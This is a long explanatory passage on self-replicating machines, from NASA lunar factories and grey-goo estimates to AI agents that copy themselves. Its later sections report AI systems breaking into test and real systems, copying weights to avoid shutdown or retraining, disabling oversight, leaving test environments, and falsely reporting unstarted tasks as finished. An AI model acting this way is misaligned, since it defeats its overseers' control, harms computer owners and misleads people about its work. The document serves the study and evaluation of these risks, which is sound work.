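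A factory would differ from these bacteria in ways that mostly favour containment. Bacteria inherit billions of years of adaptations that help them survive mutations, and they can acquire genes from their neighbours. Engineers could design factories without either ability. There would also be far fewer factories than bacteria. If one factory in 10⁸ escaped its safeguard, a population of a million would have about a 1 per cent chance of containing an escape. But biologists learned how their safeguards failed by growing trillions of cells and examining the survivors, and nobody could afford to build trillions of factories for a similar test.

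## Limiting numbers and avoiding competition for resources

Machines that copy themselves perfectly and obey every order can still harm people by becoming too numerous or by using something people need. These problems need different remedies, because a limit on numbers doesn't limit what each machine uses. Three factories beside a crewed lunar base could use up its ice, while a thousand on an empty plain might harm nobody. The lunar factory can also use its output to enlarge itself, so ten factories could grow to a hundred times their original size without building another.

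### Counting generations

NASA's team proposed limiting the number of factories with a counter in the factory's building instructions. The machine marks off each generation, and all copying stops after the last permitted one. Designers would choose the number of generations based on how many products people want, when they want them, and how long a factory takes to copy itself.

The counter works only if every copy starts with a lower number than its parent's. If a fault in the last generation of a 20-generation programme reset one machine's counter to 20, that machine could start a second population of 1,048,576.

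Ellery would make the counter a physical object, modelled on telomeres, the caps on the ends of chromosomes. A human cell's telomeres shorten each time the cell divides, and the cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions. Ellery's replicator would store its instructions in an array of small magnetic memory cells with a tail of blank ones. Before building a copy, it would remove one memory cell from its own tail and then give the copy a tail of the same reduced length. A machine with no tail left couldn't reproduce. A software error can easily change a count stored as a number, but it can't put back a memory cell that has been removed.

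The length of the tail doesn't settle the size of the population by itself. If each machine builds r copies in every round, the population after i rounds is

P = (1 + r)^i

A tail of 20 gives 1,048,576 machines if each machine makes one copy per round, and about 3.5 billion if each makes two. The machine therefore needs another counter to limit the copies per round, and Ellery warns that a fault in this counter could lead to uncontrolled replication. He compares this to cancer, in which most tumours switch on an enzyme that rebuilds the telomeres. As a last safeguard, he suggests a stored computer virus that would disable the machine's neural networks if it began a third copy in a round that allowed two.

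Freitas and Merkle expect real replicators to wear out or suffer damage after some number of copies. Once every counter has reached zero, the machines can't replace those that break down, so the population shrinks and people have to send a new seed if they still want the products. Wear alone wouldn't be enough to control numbers. If each machine built one copy a year for two years and then failed, the population would still grow by about 62 per cent a year.

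### Cutting the power

NASA's team also proposed cutting the main power line of one factory, a group of factories or all of them by sending a signal from Earth on a special channel. The team thought this would be fairly easy because a factory produces its power in one place and distributes it, whereas every cell in an animal produces its own. The method would fail if the signal didn't arrive, the receiver didn't work, or the machine had bypassed the switch.

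A few factories missed by a stop signal can restore the whole population if they can still reproduce. If the signal reaches 99.9 per cent of 1,048,576 factories, about 1,049 continue to run. If these double every year, they multiply 1,024-fold in ten years and restore the population to its old size. A signal that reached 99.9999 per cent would leave about one factory, which would take twenty years to restore the population. Making the signal a thousand times less likely to miss a factory therefore delays the regrowth by only ten years.

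People could send the signal again, but whether this helps depends on why the survivors missed it. If a hill or a burst of interference blocked it at random, a second signal would again reach 99.9 per cent of them and leave about one. If the survivors had faulty receivers, a second signal would stop none of them. They might also copy the fault into their offspring, and the regrown population would then consist entirely of machines that can't receive the signal. Microbial kill switches fail in much the same way. It would be safer to combine the signal with a supply that people can withhold, such as the imported salt that Ellery and Eiben propose, because a factory with a broken receiver would still run out of salt.

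### Crowding rules and predators

NASA's team was less confident about machines weighing between 100 kilograms and 10 tons. It thought they might be difficult to stop once they started to multiply, and that a large population of them could become almost physically impossible to control. It compared such a population to a biological ecology.

Small machines would be harder to stop partly because there would be more of them. The mass of a million lunar factories would make about a billion 100-kilogram machines, and a stop signal that reached 99.9 per cent of them would leave a million running. Small machines could also move about, and if each carried its own solar panel, there would be no central power supply to cut.

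One remedy is to build machines that respond to crowding. When too many others are nearby, each machine could stop reproducing, stop working or travel to a central plant to be dismantled. The team also mentioned duels and cannibalism, though it wanted to save the materials and information the machines had accumulated.

A crowding rule limits density rather than total numbers, and it assumes that a machine can count its neighbours. If machines stopped reproducing at ten per square kilometre, those at the edge of the population would still have empty ground ahead, so they would spread to every place they could reach. On the Moon, that would mean about 380 million machines. Selection would also weaken the rule unless the copies were exact.

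The team suggested using predator machines against a population that people had already lost control of. Some predators would attack only one type of replicator, while others could take apart any foreign machine and store the pieces. The team claimed that adding a fixed number of predators each year could control prey that grew exponentially, as long as the predators destroyed prey much faster than the prey replicated.

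This is true only if people start early enough. Let N₀ be the number of prey when the first predators arrive, r their growth rate, s the number of predators people add each year, and k the number of prey each predator destroys per year. If predators never wear out, they eventually eliminate the prey only when

s × k > r² × N₀

For a population that doubles every year, r is about 0.69. If there are 1,048,576 prey and each predator dismantles 1,000 a year, people have to add more than 504 predators a year to eliminate the prey. If they wait two more years before starting, they need to add more than 2,000 a year. The calculation also assumes that predators find prey just as fast when few are left. The last few machines, scattered over a desert or a seabed, would take much longer to find, and any that survived could start the population again.

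Predators that copied themselves could keep up more easily, but they would need population controls of their own. The team recognised that predators would have to be carefully controlled, and concluded that designing limits into the original machines is easier.

### What it means to compete

Ecologists describe competition between two species with a pair of equations named after Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra, who developed models of this kind in the 1920s. For people and machines in the same place, they are

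dP/dt = a × P × (1 − (P + αM)/K)

dM/dt = b × M × (1 − (M + βP)/L)

P is the number of people, M is the number of machines, and a and b are their growth rates when resources are plentiful. K is the number of people the place could support without machines, and L is the number of machines it could support without people. The competition coefficient α is the number of people whose room one machine takes up, and β is the number of machines whose room one person takes up.

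Suppose a valley has enough water for 1,000 people, and a machine uses half as much water as a person, so α is 0.5. If the designer holds the number of machines at 400, they use as much water as 200 people would, which leaves enough for 800 people.

Suppose that without that limit the machines could reach 4,000, because their wells are deeper. A person uses as much water as two machines, so β is 2. At 4,000, the machines use as much water as 2,000 people would, which is more people than the valley can support. Even though the machines don't attack anyone, the equations end with 4,000 machines and no people, because the machines use the water first.

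People can always keep a place in the valley if α × L is less than K. This condition doesn't contain either growth rate, so slowing replication in the example would delay the result but wouldn't be enough to protect people. A designer could instead limit the number of machines or reduce α by having the machines use something people don't need. If the machines ran on seawater and α were zero, all 1,000 people could stay however many machines there were. α can also be negative. If each machine purified the water it used plus enough for a tenth of a person, 400 machines would raise the valley's capacity to 1,040 people.

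The equations are a rough guide, because people can move away, buy water, sue the owner or switch the machines off. A machine also needs a separate coefficient for each resource it uses, since it might supply people with power while taking their land. But the equations separate the two things a designer has to control, the number of machines and how much each one takes.

Philip K. Dick's 1955 science-fiction story "Autofac", which Freitas and Merkle quote, describes a failure of both controls. After a war, automatic factories keep making goods for people who have no way to tell them the war has ended. Each factory has to stay within its own area, but nothing limits the network as a whole, and it uses up one mineral after another while trying to supply people.

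### Plants at sea, in the desert and on the Moon

In 1956, the mathematician Edward Moore proposed self-reproducing machines that would harvest the sea. As NASA's study describes it, people would release a single floating barge, which would multiply into millions within a few years. Each barge would travel to shore from time to time with salt, minerals or gold. According to *The Next Evolution*, a chapter in a history of self-replicating machines, the plan was commercially attractive because a fixed initial cost would produce a growing and theoretically unlimited yield.

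Seawater contains so much salt that the barges would hardly compete with people for it. But the physicist Freeman Dyson pointed out that so many barges might often crowd together and collide. Wrecks could build up on the seabed and along the coast and endanger ships. Other barges could consume the wrecks, but NASA's study lists complications such as telling broken machines from working ones, deciding who owns the wrecks, and disposing of parts that nobody could recycle. Barges might also enter other countries' economic zones or have military uses.

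A rough calculation supports Dyson's concern. A million barges spread evenly over the oceans would be about 19 kilometres apart, but if each came ashore once a month, more than 33,000 would arrive every day. If 1 per cent were wrecked each year, that would mean 10,000 new wrecks annually. The barges would compete with people mainly for harbours and shipping lanes, so looking only at the materials they used would miss most of the competition.

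Dyson himself suggested machines for the desert. Each would have solar panels on top, connect to a shared power grid, move on wheels or tracks, and carry the equipment to build another. According to NASA's study, one or two of them released in Arizona could grow into a one-gigawatt power station within a few years.

Suppose each machine produces a kilowatt in full sunlight from five square metres of panels. Producing a gigawatt then takes a million machines with five square kilometres of panels, which a single machine could reach in about 20 doublings. If that took three years, the machines would be doubling every 55 days. Without a limit, 16 more doublings would take less than two and a half years and require about 328,000 square kilometres, more than the area of Arizona. At five square kilometres, the machines supply useful power from sunlight that few people need. Their competition coefficient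 for land rises as they spread from empty desert to grazing land and towns.

NASA's team preferred to put replicators in space, where they wouldn't compete with an established human population. Nobody on the Moon uses ore today, so replicators there wouldn't compete with people for it. Competition would begin when the first crew arrived and wanted the same ground or ice, and by then there might be many factories. Designers would therefore have to reserve areas in advance, and the team asked whether some parts of the Moon should be off limits.

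The factories could also disrupt the surroundings of other factories and any crew, even without taking their resources. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, which suits industrial processes that need a vacuum. The team warned that small gas leaks from millions of factories could produce enough atmosphere to disrupt these processes and the electromagnetic launchers that throw cargo into space. Because one factory's leak would be harmless on its own, a limit on each factory's leakage would have to account for how many factories there might eventually be.

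Critics might see replicators on Earth as automatic strip miners. The team replied that designers could program the replicators to restore the land afterwards, and that the replicators could mine rubbish dumps for materials. These measures would reduce the damage, but restored land would still lack the ore that was removed. Selection would also tend to remove duties such as restoration.

### How fast replicators could consume the biosphere

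The most extreme form of competition would be for living matter. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, Freitas (2000) calculated how fast hypothetical microscopic machines could turn the world's plants and animals into copies of themselves, a scenario often called "grey goo". Freitas thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, because one that could digest every kind of living matter would be extremely difficult to design.

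He estimated that all living things together weigh about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms and are 23 per cent carbon. A minimal replicator might contain 70 million atoms and copy itself in 100 seconds. A single replicator would need about 109 doublings to use all that carbon. If nothing slowed the machines down, and each part of a new machine began working as soon as it was finished, this would take just over two hours.

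Several things would slow them down:

- *Distance.* Machines that drifted on the wind at 10 metres a second would take about a month to cover the Earth from a single starting point. But this limit protects people only against an accident. Somebody who released them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could reduce the time to about six hours.
- *Materials.* Some designs need up to 41 times as high a proportion of sulphur as living matter contains. If the machines had to wait for sulphur, copying could take 41 times as long. A different design might need less of it.
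- *Energy.* Living matter on land holds about 100 million joules per square metre, at least ten times what sunlight provides in an eight-hour day. That is a rich source, but diamond-like machines store more energy than the matter they are made from, so the machines might not be able to convert all of it.
- *Heat.* Freitas assumed that processing each kilogram would release about 100 million joules. The faster the machines worked, the hotter their surroundings would become.

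From the heat, he estimated that machines working slowly enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to consume the biosphere. He chose that amount of warming because it was near the level that climate scientists would notice immediately. Twenty months is therefore roughly how long the machines would take if they were to avoid detection by their heat. Faster machines could finish sooner but would be easier to detect.

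In a mailing-list reply to the paper, McCluskey (2000) objected that machines could destroy living things without fully processing them. They might convert 10 per cent of what they cut up and store the rest for later. This would release much less heat at first, so destruction could spread about ten times as fast for the same warming, taking about two months instead of 20. The objection seems right, because people care about when the forest dies, however long the machines then take to process it.

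McCluskey also doubted that early detection would be enough, because people often detect wildfires and invasions early and still can't stop them. In another online discussion of the paper, Hal Finney argued that grey goo could destroy the world long before anyone had built a global defence against it. Bradbury (2000) replied that existing infrared sensors could find very small hot spots, but somebody would still have to destroy the machines once they were found. Freitas and Merkle report that Freitas thought effective countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy.

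The choice of materials also affects competition. According to Freitas's figures, aluminium makes up about 8 per cent of the Earth's crust but only about a ten-millionth of the human body, while carbon is hundreds of times more concentrated in living things than in rock. A machine built mainly from aluminium compounds would therefore gain little by consuming living matter for its parts, whereas living matter would be the best source of material for a machine built from carbon. But rock contains very little usable energy, so an aluminium machine would still need sunlight or fuel, and might compete with people for those.

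### Robots that build robots

Machines could also multiply in a less exotic way, through industry automating itself. NASA's team expected robots to become cheaper if other robots made them. Cheaper robots would be worth using for more jobs, and the extra demand would pay for further automation. The team used the term "superautomation" for the end state, in which a national industry could run and expand with hardly any human labour. The industry as a whole would be a self-replicating system, even if no single robot could copy itself.

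Estimates of how fast such an industry could grow vary widely. NASA's study cites a 1979 design by Waldron and colleagues for a partly self-replicating factory that would produce its own mass of metal products in under six days, compared with a working year for the lunar factory. If a whole factory could double every six days, it would grow a thousandfold in about two months instead of ten working years.

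The faster estimate leaves out the parts the factory can't make, such as microchips, which somebody has to supply to complete a new factory. Growth rates like these are calculated from designs, because nobody has built a complete replicating factory.

Human labour can be a bottleneck in the same way. Suppose robots can do 95 per cent of the work of building a robot, and people have to do the rest. If the workforce could build 1,000 robots a year alone, it could build at most 20,000 with robots' help, however many robots were available. Annual production would rise quickly at first and then level off. Exponential growth would continue only if robots took over the remaining 5 per cent or the human workforce grew as well.

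Limited demand could also slow growth. NASA's team considered a replicating factory that grows a thousandfold over 20 years without selling anything, and calculated how long it would then take to repay the investment. If the original factory could produce goods worth its own cost each year, the enlarged one would repay the investment in about nine hours with no inflation, and in about two days with inflation or interest at 10 per cent a year. At 50 per cent, it would take about three years. These figures assume that people buy a thousand times as many goods at the same price. The team acknowledged that a flood of products would lower prices and profits, which would give owners a reason to stop expanding, unless they feared losing sales to rivals who kept growing.

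### Whose interests count

A machine that helps its owner can still compete with other people. Suppose a field of self-replicating solar machines earns its owners 100 million dollars a year and lowers other people's electricity bills by 50 million. It also costs ranchers 5 million in lost grazing and power-station workers 40 million in lost wages. People as a whole gain 105 million dollars a year, but the ranchers and workers lose 45 million. The competition coefficient is therefore positive for ranchers even though it is negative for electricity customers.

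Making the machine's drives subordinate to its owners doesn't solve this problem. If the owners want the ranchers' land, a perfectly obedient machine will take it. Somebody else has to restrain the owners, by law or by making them pay for the resources their machines use.

Dyson said in a 1972 lecture, which Freitas and Merkle quote, that self-reproducing machines could quickly relieve the economic difficulties of rich and poor nations alike or quickly bring about an ecological disaster, depending on how wisely people used them. NASA's team was more worried about how people would divide the gains. It expected countries without the technology to fear falling further behind, and thought other nations might see American factories on the Moon as an attempt to seize the common heritage of mankind.

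Replication also makes ownership harder to settle. If a company leases a factory to another country and the factory builds copies from that country's soil, the copies could belong to either the company or the country. The team suggested that the country might keep the copies and pay a royalty on what they produced, but expected such agreements to become complicated within a few generations of machines.

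A seller could avoid the dispute by selling what the team called a "mule", a factory that makes products but lacks some part or program needed to copy itself. This would limit the number of factories and protect the seller's profits. But buyers would depend on the seller for every new factory, which would give them a reason to look for the missing part or program. The team predicted a black market in "bootstrap kits" that restored a mule's ability to copy itself, and doubted that any government or company could hold back the spread of the technology for long.

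## Software agents that can copy themselves

A program can copy itself by copying its files and running them, whereas NASA's lunar factory would need a year and 100 tons of new machinery. AI agents are the programs most likely to copy themselves unaided. An agent combines a large language model with ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that lets the model run commands and use other programs. The model consists mainly of its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A complete copy needs the weights, the scaffold and another computer that can run them.

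### What becomes easier and what becomes harder

Software makes one of the four conditions for success, faithful inheritance, much easier to meet. A 100-gigabyte model contains 800 billion bits, about three times as many as the description of the lunar factory, but computers routinely move files of that size without error. The parent also doesn't build the machine its copy runs on, so it can't pass on physical defects such as a worn tool or a crooked arm.

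Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, tested less exact ways for a language model to reproduce. The model can write out a "genome" that trains its offspring, copy its weights with mutations, or teach its offspring from samples of its own output. Under selection, small models adapted to narrow niches and their mutation rates fell. Unlike any organism, a language model can lower its own mutation rate to zero, which may limit its evolution. Hintze found that teaching offspring is still technically and economically infeasible for large models, so a large agent that reproduced today would probably just copy its weights.

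Copies with identical weights can still behave differently, because an agent also acts on its instructions and notes. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* describes a test by the AI company Anthropic in which copies of a small model read notes that earlier copies had left about setting up a model on new hardware. Their success rate rose from 45 to 84 per cent by the fifth generation. The notes improved the copies' performance without changing their weights. A note could pass on a bad habit in the same way, and a checksum on the weights wouldn't detect it.

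Limiting the number of copies is harder with software. Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that a small model spreading across cheap household devices might double in number within days. If it doubled every two days, it would pass a million copies in 40 days, while the lunar factory would need 20 working years to do the same. Growth would slow once the program ran short of devices it could enter.

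A program also can't make computer chips, so the number of copies can't exceed what existing computers can run. Chips are therefore a kind of vitamin part that people have already distributed by the billion. Nearly every computer belongs to somebody, so a program that takes one over competes with the computer's owner from the first copy. A program that rents a computer at $2 an hour would need about $1,440 a month to keep running.

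Keeping drives subordinate is also harder, because enforcing an order to stop means finding and disabling every copy, not just cutting one power line. Giving an agent the intended drives poses the same difficulty as with any other trained machine, because its developers choose only the reward, and the goal results from training.

### Testing the parts of the job

In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, the most systematic set of self-replication tests. It divides replication into an agent's ability to obtain its weights, get them running on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and keep its access without coming back under human control. AISI tests these four abilities separately, in 20 groups of tasks, with simulated versions of outside services where possible.

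The results are more informative when a model fails. If replication has been divided into the right abilities, a model that lacks any one of them probably can't replicate by itself, but having them all doesn't guarantee that a model can combine them.

AISI tested seven models, and none could do everything. The best one scored above 50 per cent in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks and, on the hardest versions of the tasks, in nine. The scoring is generous because it counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model that succeeded in only 6.7 per cent of its attempts at a task would have an even chance of being counted as solving it.

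The models were good at using the websites of cloud computing companies, but all of them failed a simulated identity check of the kind banks use, and they had trouble setting up copies that would keep running. The scores may understate what some models could do, because some reported finishing tasks they hadn't started, and others refused to continue after detecting that they were in a simulation.

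AISI's later *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results over time for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. AISI nonetheless thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions, where they would have to complete several steps in sequence without anyone noticing. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later steps of installing copies and keeping them running.

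If an agent must complete four independent steps to copy itself and has a 60 per cent chance of completing each, it completes all four only about 13 per cent of the time. If each copy can try five computers before somebody shuts it down, it leaves 0.65 copies on average, and the line dies out after an average of about three copies, counting the first. If the chance at each step rises to 80 per cent, each copy leaves about two more on average, and the population roughly doubles every generation.

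A moderate improvement in component skills could therefore turn a population that dies out into one that grows. We can't predict when this will happen from component scores alone, because it also depends on how quickly people find and remove the copies. Neither RepliBench nor the demonstrations of complete copying measure that.

### The claim from Fudan University

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai made the best-known early claim of complete copying, in a paper titled "Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line". According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, they tested one model from Meta and one from Alibaba, ten times each. Meta's model produced a separate, working copy in five trials and Alibaba's in nine.

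The researchers set up two scenarios. In one, the agent had to detect that it was about to be shut down and copy itself before that happened. In the other, it had to make a copy that would then copy itself. Without human help, the agents explored the computer, made a plan and fixed problems such as missing files.

The main criticism is that the agents were following instructions. The researchers also gave them a scaffold with the necessary tools, and the agents didn't have to break into anything. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a 2026 paper from the research group Palisade, counts the Fudan work among demonstrations in which the agent already had access to its target. Ten trials are also too few to measure a success rate precisely, since five successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

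The experiment is still good evidence that these agents could carry out the copying step, which takes planning and some problem-solving. Neither model was among the most capable of its time. But the researchers tested only one of RepliBench's four abilities in any depth. The agents didn't have to get past any protection around their weights, pay for a computer or stay hidden from anyone trying to remove them.

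### The results of 2026

Palisade's experiment added the missing step of gaining access. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that a model broke into another computer in a test network and installed a working copy of itself, and that the copy then did the same to a third. The chain continued for three steps. Palisade believes this is the first demonstration of its kind.

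The most widely quoted figure from the study, 81 per cent, is the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, at breaking in and installing the weights of Qwen3.5, a model that anyone can download. Claude didn't copy itself, which would have required it to obtain its own weights first, and Anthropic doesn't publish those. The blog Live in the Future gives a success rate of 6 per cent for May 2025, so AI models appear to have improved quickly at installing a model that somebody has supplied.

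The test computers were easy targets because the researchers had deliberately put weaknesses in them, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. The security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such environments to "soft jelly" and said even moderate monitoring might make the results look much less frightening. He added that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new copy would attract attention. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, another expert, Watkins, says the most powerful models currently need too many resources to spread this way.

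Newer work weakens both objections without removing them. On the problem of size, Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, studied small models that might run on household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. The larger model GLM-5.2 and others at least as strong completed the whole process in simplified tests. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman predicted that small models would reach the same level by the end of the year if they kept improving at their past rate.

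These tests also did not show a model sustaining itself. 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事*, a Chinese news report on the research, explains that GLM-5.2 spread a smaller model through an isolated network, so GLM-5.2 again acted as an installer. Michael Bailey, a Georgia Tech professor who studies networks of hijacked devices, told Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that "self-replicating" was "somewhat of a misnomer" for the research. Gaining access was trivial in the test, and he thinks AI will mainly make existing kinds of attack cheaper, but he expects self-replicating models to appear eventually. Anthropic says that no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" exists today, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices*.

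O'Reilly's point about easy targets looks weaker after a test that AISI published in December 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a simulated company network with realistic defences and no planted weaknesses. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, gained control of the target systems in every completed run, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

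This result covers only one of the skills needed for self-replication, since none of the models' tasks involved copying. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Still, skill at gaining access no longer looks like the main obstacle for the strongest models. The untested parts are harder to simulate. A copy would have to earn enough money to cover its costs or stay hidden for months while people tried to remove it.

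### Where a tendency to copy comes from

An agent that can copy itself may have no tendency to do so. Any such tendency could come from an instruction, a habit acquired in training, or the agent's own planning, as an instrumental drive. A designer can easily remove an instruction, but retraining a habit is harder, and an instrumental drive may return whenever copying is useful for some other goal.

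Nearly all the demonstrations start with an instruction. The Fudan and Palisade researchers told their agents to copy themselves, so the results are evidence that the agents can do it and will follow instructions. Even Fudan's "shutdown avoidance" scenario doesn't show that a model wanted to survive, because the researchers had told it what to do when a shutdown was coming.

A better test gives the agent a task without telling it that copying itself would help. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes two tests closer to this. In one, an agent has to keep a service running as demand changes. In the other, an automatic process periodically shuts down parts of the service to reclaim resources. Copying under these conditions would be more informative than copying on command, but still ambiguous, because engineers normally meet rising demand by starting more copies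 of a program and the agent might be following the thousands of examples in its training data. To tell habit from planning, researchers could make copying useless for the task and see whether the agent still did it, or make copying useful in a way that ordinary engineering manuals don't describe.

There is some evidence that models can plan to copy themselves. AISI's account of RepliBench cites earlier experiments in which models tried to disable oversight or move their weights out of human control to achieve a goal they had been given. In other experiments it cites, Anthropic's researchers trained a model in ways that conflicted with its values, and the model sometimes tried to copy its weights elsewhere to preserve those values. AISI concludes that a lack of ability may be holding models back more than a lack of motivation.

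That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. The experiments show that models sometimes choose to copy themselves when copying is obviously useful, but researchers constructed those situations, so the results don't show how often an agent doing ordinary work would do the same. By contrast, some models in RepliBench refused tasks they had been instructed to complete.

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of AISI's trends report, says there is no evidence yet of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. This suggests that such attempts are not common, but they could still happen rarely. If researchers watched 3,000 runs and saw no attempts, the true rate could still be as high as one in a thousand (at the 95 per cent confidence level). At that rate, an agent that people ran a million times a day would make about a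 thousand attempts daily.

Real incidents have so far involved unauthorised access. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (July 2026) reported that Anthropic's models had entered real systems during a test and treated them as part of the exercise. In another incident that year, according to Digital Trends, OpenAI agents left their test environment and exchanged notes while breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Neither outlet reports that a model copied itself. The incidents show that a test environment can fail to contain an agent, and that an agent can do harm outside it while pursuing its assigned task.

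### What the rules require

Proposals for AI rules addressed self-replication well before agents could copy themselves. One of the Asilomar AI Principles, which researchers drew up at a 2017 conference in California, calls for strict safety and control measures on systems designed to improve or copy themselves in ways that could rapidly increase their quality or quantity. It doesn't call for a ban, and signing the principles created no legal duty.

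In March 2024, a group of Chinese and Western scientists that included Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in Beijing and went further than earlier statements. They proposed several red lines, including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. Read literally, this covers ability as well as behaviour, so it would rule out any model that could do what the Fudan models did, even if nobody ever asked it to. A rule against copying without approval would be easier to obey but would apply only after a system had broken it.

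The Beijing statement isn't binding either. A wider appeal in September 2025 asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and gave autonomous self-replication as an example. In December 2026, ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still calling for an international agreement that people must always keep control of AI systems. His proposal doesn't single out self-replication.

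The preamble to the European Union's AI Act lists models that copy themselves among the possible risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The preamble creates no duties by itself, but the Act requires providers of these general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce serious risks, and report serious incidents. A provider might therefore have to test for self-replication and take precautions, but it doesn't have to get approval for each copy or prove that its model can't replicate.

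California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these risks to include a model that evades its developer's control and causes many deaths or enormous damage. A model that slowly copied itself across household devices might not meet that definition.

Older laws against computer misuse cover part of the problem. A US court convicted Robert Morris under one of them in 1990 for releasing his worm. These laws apply to people and usually depend on what the person knew or intended. They therefore fit someone who orders an agent to spread through other people's computers much better than someone whose agent spreads as an unplanned step in a task they thought was harmless.

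Developers' policies on self-replication used to be more specific. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason to adopt stricter safeguards. In 2024, the company turned this into a checkpoint for further assessment. According to one blog's reading of the policy, in Live in the Future, the February 2026 version dropped the checkpoint entirely. OpenAI also counted self-replication among its critical risks in 2023, but its 2025 framework moved it to a list of research topics that don't trigger particular safeguards.

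A reasonable argument for these changes is that replication depends on more general skills, such as breaking into computers, so a developer that measures those skills may notice the danger earlier. But a threshold for hacking doesn't cover a model that has modest hacking skills but becomes good at keeping copies of itself running. Each company also writes its own policy, so it can change the threshold when a model approaches it.

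These policies also do little once a developer has published a model's weights. Anyone could download both models in the Fudan experiment. A developer can refuse to run such a model on its own computers, but it can't recall the copies that other people already have.
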